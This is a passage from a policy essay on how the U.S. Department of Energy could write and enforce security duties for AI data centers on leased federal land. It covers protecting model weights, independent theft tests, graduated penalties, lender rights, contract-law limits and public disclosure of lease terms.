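### Why officials got power terms and not AI terms

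Voters care about electricity bills. Trump announced the pledge to calm opposition to data centers, according to Inside Climate News, and that opposition was about costs and local harm. A county commissioner who wins money for schools can point to it at the next election. Protecting model weights from foreign spies would benefit the whole country, but hardly anyone in Pike County would notice.

The power terms also fitted what the developers needed. SB Energy needs transmission lines before it can run most of the campus, so its main concession was to pay for them itself. Utilities and regulators were already in the negotiations and could refuse service or approval, whereas no comparable body had to approve OpenAI's security.

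Another possible explanation is that officials didn't know what to ask for. A utility can state its demands in megawatts and dollars, but FAI found that AI companies and data center operators were still improvising some of their own security rules in February 2026. Officials have less of an excuse now that NIST has drafted guidance for AI data centers. The guidance treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on operators, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*. That emphasis suits a lease because the operator often leases the land from DOE.

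Site developers couldn't have promised tests of models they don't own, but OpenAI could have promised tests of its own models. By August it had signed the national pledge and was making its own promises in Ohio. It will publish a yearly report on local hiring, community spending, water and energy, and it plans a technical paper with Nvidia on keeping a large campus running reliably. OpenAI could have added a line about security incidents to the yearly report with almost no extra work.

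The most likely reason is that DOE didn't treat AI duties as a priority in these deals. It was willing to ask for security terms when it wanted them. At Oak Ridge, it asked bidders for years of detailed disclosures about foreign investors, even though no local voters were demanding them.

The electricity pledge also suggests a way around a common objection. AI Lab Watch argues that strong security requires coordination because a company that adopted SL5 alone would fall behind its competitors. A lease with one developer makes this problem worse. But the White House got seven rivals to accept the same electricity terms on the same day. If those companies pledged to protect model weights to Security Level 3, none of them would gain an advantage by refusing those terms in a lease. This pledge would be nonbinding at first, like the first one, but DOE could then write its terms into leases, as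 it did at Portsmouth.

### Levers that don't depend on land

The federal government can also deal with AI companies directly, wherever their computers are. It did so twice in June 2026, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Trump ordered officials to create a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed unavailable until July 1.

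Export controls put far more pressure on an AI company than a lease could. At $100 billion of revenue per gigawatt-year, losing one gigawatt for those 19 days would cost about $5.2 billion. That is an upper limit, because many customers would have switched to Anthropic's older models. Anthropic could not have avoided the order by moving the models to a different building, but a company that dislikes a DOE lease can rent elsewhere.

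| Lever | Companies it reaches | What it can achieve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site lease | Those using the federal land | Guards, inspections, protected weights, tests before internal use | A company can build elsewhere |
| Voluntary early access | Those that agree to take part | Government tests before release | A company can withdraw; internal use may escape |
| Export controls | Any company whose model Commerce restricts | Rapid withdrawal of a model | Blunt, and hard to predict |
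| Incident-reporting rule | Every operator the rule covers | Prompt reports of breaches | Doesn't prevent the breach |
| Federal purchasing terms | Those selling to the government | Reports and minimum security | Misses companies that don't sell to it |

Export controls have the advantage that they worked within days and required no bargain, but nobody outside the government can tell in advance what will trigger them. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials were also withholding details of the voluntary framework. A company can't plan a building around an unpublished standard the way it can around a written lease clause. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't protect the copies of its weights that the company keeps.

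Early access overlaps more with what a lease could require. If OpenAI already gives officials 30 days with each model before release, promising this in a lease would add little to its obligations, and DOE would mainly gain a commitment that OpenAI couldn't drop at will. DOE would gain more by asking for tests before OpenAI uses a model internally, which could be months before release. OpenAI might want something in return, such as a promise that passing the tests would protect the model from a sudden export ban. DOE can't make that promise alone, because the Commerce Department controls exports.

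For incident reports, a general rule would work better than a lease. IAPS recommends that the Department of Homeland Security cover AI data centers in its planned rule on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and that agencies require reports from the companies they buy from. A general rule would also make developers more willing to sign DOE's leases. The inequality compares a federal site with the developer's next-best site, so a duty that applies at both does not make DOE's land less attractive. If every large data center had to report thefts of model weights, DOE could use its bargaining power for duties that only a landlord can easily check, such as controlling who enters the building.

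## Enforcing obligations over the life of a lease

A lease may run for 30 years, and a duty such as controlling who enters a building applies every day of it. DOE would have to keep checking compliance long after the officials who negotiated the lease had left their jobs.

As a hypothetical example, suppose Brookfield's campus at Paducah opens in 2031 under a lease with the security duty drafted earlier, and an AI company rents a building there. In 2033, the DOE-approved tester obtains the harmless file that stands in for the company's model weights and carries it out on a drive.

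### How DOE would find out

DOE would learn of this failure the same day, because the tester has to send it the findings directly. A real theft is harder to spot. A thief who copies model weights leaves the originals in place, so the company may not notice, and if it does, it has commercial reasons not to report it. DOE would need something to check the company's reports against, such as access logs or a guard's eyewitness account.

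The kickback clause in the Oak Ridge terms is a useful model because it directs reports to the agency's inspector general or the Attorney General. An AI clause could similarly let employees, such as a guard, report a hidden theft to the inspector general instead of the office that is trying to get the campus finished.

DOE can also lose control of the land where its own measuring equipment stands. Salley (2026), in *‘Any pumping could pull the plumes off-site’*, reported that DOE's air monitors and six groundwater wells at Piketon are now on the data center developer's land. DOE told the developer that it needs the developer's permission to keep them there. Days earlier, Ohio's environmental agency had warned that pumping near the site could draw plumes of TCE, an industrial solvent, off the old plant's land. If DOE can need permission to measure pollution from its own plant, it could easily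 lose access to a log server in a tenant's building. A lease should reserve space for DOE's monitoring equipment, and DOE's right of access to it, for the full term.

Outside assessors could do much of the checking, but a company that chooses and pays its own assessor will tend to choose a lenient one. The Department of Energy (DOE) addressed this problem for environmental reviews at Oak Ridge by proposing that the developer pay for a contractor that DOE would choose and direct. The same arrangement would work for the yearly attempt to steal the substitute file.

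### Who would judge the breach

The Oak Ridge terms put a real estate contracting officer in charge of administering the lease. That officer probably couldn't tell whether the theft at Paducah was a breach, or who was responsible for it. The tester may have used a badge that the AI company had forgotten to cancel and a loading dock that Brookfield had left unguarded. Determining responsibility would take a network engineer, a physical security specialist and a lawyer.

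DOE already divides work this way on environmental questions. If a developer wants to start work before the environmental review ends, it writes to the contracting officer, and a separate compliance officer decides whether to allow it. For AI duties, a security specialist could decide whether the tenant had broken the lease, and the contracting officer could then apply the remedy.

Oversight by ten people at $250,000 each, plus $2 million of testing, would cost $4.5 million a year. That is about 0.02 percent of the $21.6 billion a year that a 1.8-gigawatt campus brings in if its computing is rented out at ordinary rates.

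Funding enforcement is difficult because a federal agency generally can't spend a tenant's payments unless Congress has said it may. Local governments have more freedom. Pike County proposes that SB Energy put $2 million into a fund for the county's documented costs and top it up twice, by up to $2 million each time, when the balance falls below $250,000. DOE could get a similar result by having the tenant pay the assessor directly, though it would still need some experts on staff to read the findings.

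### What auditors have found

Agencies often neglect this work. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found weak oversight of several kinds of property deals.

GAO's *Federal Real Property* examined 58 surplus properties that agencies had transferred to new owners on condition that the owners use them for an agreed public purpose. GAO could assess the monitoring of 41, and agencies had skipped required checks on 36 of those. One reason was short staffing, and GAO later reported that the program for historic properties had the equivalent of fewer than two full-time employees nationwide.

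The new owners mostly kept their promises anyway. They were using 51 of the 58 properties as agreed, and another four had gone back to the government. But monitoring probably matters more for an AI company than it did for these owners, who had usually asked for the property because they wanted to use it that way, and whose neighbors could see whether a park was still a park. An AI company saves money by cutting security, and people living near a data center in Paducah couldn't see the cuts from outside.

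The findings on leases are closer to DOE's situation. GAO's *Bureau of Reclamation* (1991) examined land-use agreements with Scottsdale, Arizona. The bureau had to approve development plans, but it lacked adequate procedures for checking that lessees then built and ran their facilities as agreed. DOE could repeat this mistake by studying a tenant's security plan closely before signing the lease, then not checking whether the tenant follows it.

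Twenty years later, GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2011) criticized how the military managed its enhanced-use leases, the type the Army now offers to data centers. The services weren't regularly tracking the program's running costs. Some had also leased out property they might need during the lease, and GAO warned that ending such a lease early could be expensive. The Defense Department agreed with all of GAO's recommendations. These audits suggest that a lease with no named inspector and no budget will probably go unchecked, but they are old and none concerns AI, so they can't show how DOE would behave.

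### Notice, repair and money

After finding a breach, DOE would normally notify the tenant and allow a cure period, which is time to fix the problem. Sixty days is reasonable for a damaged fence but far too long for a security flaw that exposes the model weights, since a thief could exploit it the same night. For such flaws, the lease should set two deadlines, perhaps 72 hours to block unauthorized access and 60 days to fix the flaw itself.

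If someone has stolen real weights, no repair will get them back, so the lease has to define what counts as a cure. It could require the company to preserve the evidence, help investigators, fix the weakness and pass a new test.

Money is the obvious next step. Suppose a tenant saves an amount G by ignoring a duty and expects DOE to catch it with probability p. A charge F removes the incentive only if

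> F > G / p

The security costs assumed earlier include $100 million a year per gigawatt for guards, screeners and testers, or $180 million a year for Paducah. If a tenant could skip all of that with a 50% chance of being caught, DOE would need to charge more than $360 million to deter it. If the chance of being caught were 90%, $200 million would be enough. Better inspection therefore allows smaller charges, which DOE is more likely to collect.

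Courts also limit how large a charge a contract can set. They enforce an agreed sum that reasonably estimates the harm from a breach, but not one meant as a punishment. In *Priebe & Sons v. United States* (1947), a supplier of dried eggs missed the government's deadline for inspection but had the eggs ready when the government called for them. The Supreme Court wouldn't let the government keep the sum its contract set for missing the deadline, because the delay had done no harm. A tenant that failed a security test without losing any real weights would likewise argue that its failure did no harm. DOE would have a stronger case for charging for things it can price, such as another test, extra inspectors and the wages the tenant saved by leaving posts empty.

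DOE also needs a way to collect money from a tenant. A government buyer can deduct money from a contractor's next payment, as the kickback clause allows the contracting officer to do. But a tenant pays DOE, so there may be nothing to deduct from. A bond for security failures, like the demolition bond at Oak Ridge but smaller, would let DOE collect without first winning a lawsuit.

### Why closing the campus is a weak threat

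DOE's right to end an Oak Ridge lease over a serious security risk looks like a very large threat on paper. At the typical cost given by Epoch AI, a 1.8-gigawatt campus is worth about $79 billion, including its computers. A tenant that could save $180 million by breaching its obligations, with a 50% chance of being caught, would be deterred if it thought there was at least about a 1-in-220 chance that DOE would then close the campus.

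The tenant might reasonably think closure is less likely than that after a first failed test. Closure would end hundreds of permanent jobs and leave 2 gigawatts of new gas plants without their main customer. The government would have to explain to Congress why it had shut down a project it had celebrated over a test theft that caused no loss. Under terms like those at Oak Ridge, the tenant would also have to demolish whatever DOE told it to. At Portsmouth, OpenAI could move much of the work to adjacent land.

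The loss would also fall partly on the wrong people. The AI company may own the computers and can eventually install them elsewhere, but the buildings belong to the developer, and the lenders may have more money in them than the developer does.

Lenders therefore protect themselves before they lend. When a ground lease is financed, the landlord typically has to send the lender a copy of any default notice and give it extra time to fix the problem. The lender can take over the lease or bring in another operator. If the lease ends, the lender can usually demand a new one on the same terms. The lender often doesn't have to fix a breach that only the original tenant could fix, which would probably include a past theft of model weights.

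These rights make termination slow. If the tenant has 60 days to fix a breach and the lender has another 90, five months pass before DOE can act, and a foreclosure could add a year. The rights also make termination less final, because the likely result is a new operator in the same building. That may be a good result if the new operator also takes on the AI duty.

DOE has a chance to insist on this because its Oak Ridge terms barred the tenant from pledging the lease to a lender without written approval. DOE could make that approval conditional on the lender agreeing that every replacement operator would sign the AI clause. Lenders might also help with enforcement, because a bank that has lent $10 billion for a campus will want to see the test results if a bad one could threaten its loan.

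Smaller penalties are more believable because DOE could use them without wrecking the project. A lease might set them out like this.

| Breach | Response | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| A report is late | Written notice and a charge for DOE's extra work | Whoever owed the report |
| The tester gets the substitute file out | 72 hours to block the route; a new test within 60 days | Whoever controlled the failed door or system |
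| The company fails the new test | The affected computers stay off until it passes | The AI company |
| The company hides a real theft | It loses the right to use the campus, and DOE refers the case to prosecutors | The AI company |
| The developer keeps admitting companies without approved plans | DOE ends the lease for that building, subject to the lender's rights | The developer |

The third response is probably the most useful. At the earlier estimate of $100 billion in yearly revenue per gigawatt, switching off a tenth of a 470-megawatt building for a week would cost an AI company up to $90 million. The loss would hurt the company without endangering the loan or the power plants, and the company could end it by fixing the problem. DOE should avoid simply ordering the weights off the site, because the company might move them to a less secure building that DOE can't inspect.

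A company will sometimes dispute a finding, and it should be able to appeal, since a mistaken shutdown would be costly. The lease could specify that the restriction stays in place during a short appeal and that the company will be compensated if it wins.

### When the government changes its mind

Biden's order on AI infrastructure lasted 190 days. A signed lease is harder to undo, because the government usually has to pay if it breaks a contract.

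The leading case is *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996). In the 1980s, regulators persuaded healthy savings institutions to take over failing ones by offering favorable accounting treatment, which made it easier to meet capital requirements. Congress largely ended that treatment in 1989, and regulators seized some of the institutions for having too little capital. The Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages.

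In *Winstar*, the government had relied on the sovereign-acts doctrine, under which it owes no contract damages when a public and general act it takes as a sovereign interferes with the contract. In *Horowitz v. United States* (1925), a man who had bought silk from the government couldn't ship it in time because federal officials had banned silk from rail freight. He lost because the ban applied to everyone. The defense failed in *Winstar*, though the justices in the majority disagreed about why. Three of them thought that a law aimed largely at escaping the government's own promises didn't qualify.

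Two oil companies paid $156 million for leases that gave them the right to explore off North Carolina, and Congress then passed a law that delayed approval of their plans. In *Mobil Oil Exploration v. United States* (2000), the Supreme Court ordered the government to return the money.

No court has applied these cases to AI duties, so the results in this table are predictions.

| Change after signing | Likely result |
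|---|---|
| Congress requires every large AI company to test its models | The tenant must comply and probably gets no damages |
| DOE orders only its existing tenants to test models | DOE probably breaks the lease and owes damages |
| DOE updates a security standard under a clause that allows it | No breach |
| A new administration stops enforcing an AI duty | The duty lapses in practice, and the tenant has no complaint |

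The last row shows the main weakness of putting AI duties in a lease. The tenant can sue if DOE adds a duty, but it has no reason to object if DOE drops one, and nobody else is a party to the contract. A lease therefore protects companies from a stricter president better than it protects the public from a more lenient one. DOE could make it harder to drop a duty quietly by committing to publish any waiver with its reasons, or by giving another body, such as the Commerce Department or the state, its own right to enforce the duty. A determined administration could still amend the lease with the tenant's consent.

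Having to pay damages might not restrain DOE much either. Latitude Media's *How Trump's attacks on offshore wind could put data centers at risk* explains that the money for the wind buyouts came from the Judgment Fund, a permanent Treasury account for judgments and settlements, so Congress didn't have to vote on it. TotalEnergies took $928 million to give up two leases. The government couldn't cancel those leases under their terms without first suspending operations for five years, and it had never ordered a suspension. The strong terms protected the company's money, but the wind projects still ended.

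### Promoter, landlord and lender

The Department of Energy (DOE) would be enforcing these duties against projects it wants to succeed. Its Oak Ridge terms give the goal in choosing companies as "rapidly developing AI data center capacity". If DOE also lent money to a project and bought computing from it, DOE could be its landlord, lender and customer at once. Switching off a building might then delay repayment of DOE's own loan.

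Congress has faced this problem before with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Critics argued that the commission put promotion ahead of regulation. In 1974 Congress split it up, giving the regulation of commercial reactors to a new commission and the development work to an agency that later became part of DOE.

Defenders of DOE can reply that it still combines these roles at its own nuclear sites. It pays contractors to run the sites and can fine them for breaking nuclear safety rules or mishandling secrets. It has long used assessors who don't report to the offices running the sites. An independent board, created in 1988, also reviews safety at the defense sites and publishes recommendations, though it can't order DOE to follow them.

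This reply shows that one department can do both jobs if it keeps them separate and allows outside scrutiny. But DOE's power to fine its contractors comes from laws on nuclear safety and classified information, which don't cover a private tenant's model weights. Contractors also depend on DOE for income, whereas a developer would pay DOE rent. DOE should copy the separation by having an assessor from outside the site office decide whether there had been a breach. The site office would then have ten days to apply the listed remedy or explain in writing to the inspector general why it hadn't.

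DOE's inspector general found that the department had awarded uranium work at Portsmouth to Centrus Energy without competitive bidding, according to Latitude Media. Audits like this usually come after the decision, so they can expose weak enforcement but can't take the place of enforcement.

### What the public can see

The U.S. Department of Energy has published very little about the lease it signed at Portsmouth. Its *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026) summarizes the lease in one paragraph. The most detailed public terms are for Oak Ridge, where nobody has signed a lease.

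Pike County was more open and published its proposed terms for comment. A resident recorded the whole 76-minute meeting at which the commissioners approved the terms, and Salley checked the claims they made there against documents and earlier reporting. Outsiders cannot check claims about an AI duty this way when the lease is unpublished.

Anyone can request a copy of a federal lease under the Freedom of Information Act, but DOE can withhold confidential business information, and a request may take months. SB Energy's plan to sell shares could also make a lease public, because companies must file their most important contracts with the securities regulator. But a ground lease for one or two of 17 buildings might not be important enough to require filing.

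Some secrecy is justified, because guard schedules, network diagrams and news of an unrepaired weakness would help a thief. But DOE could safely publish the duty, the standard it uses, who does the testing and what happens after a failure. It could also publish each test result once the company had fixed any problem the test found.

### Signs of a real condition

An outsider with a copy of the lease, or even a good summary, could look for these signs:

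- **The right signature.** The company that controls the model weights has signed. A promise from the developer alone is probably nominal.
- **A test that someone can fail.** The lease names a standard and a deadline. "Appropriate security" means whatever the tenant wants it to mean.
- **An assessor the tenant didn't choose.** DOE gets the findings at the same time as the company.
- **Money and staff.** DOE can name the official responsible and the budget for the work.
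- **A penalty DOE would really use.** If the only remedy is closing the campus, the tenant can ignore small failures.
- **A duty that outlasts the tenant.** The lender has agreed that any replacement operator must accept it.
- **Public waivers.** DOE can't drop the duty without publishing that it has done so.
- **A record of failures.** After several years of serious testing, somebody should have failed. If every company has passed every test, the tests are probably too easy.
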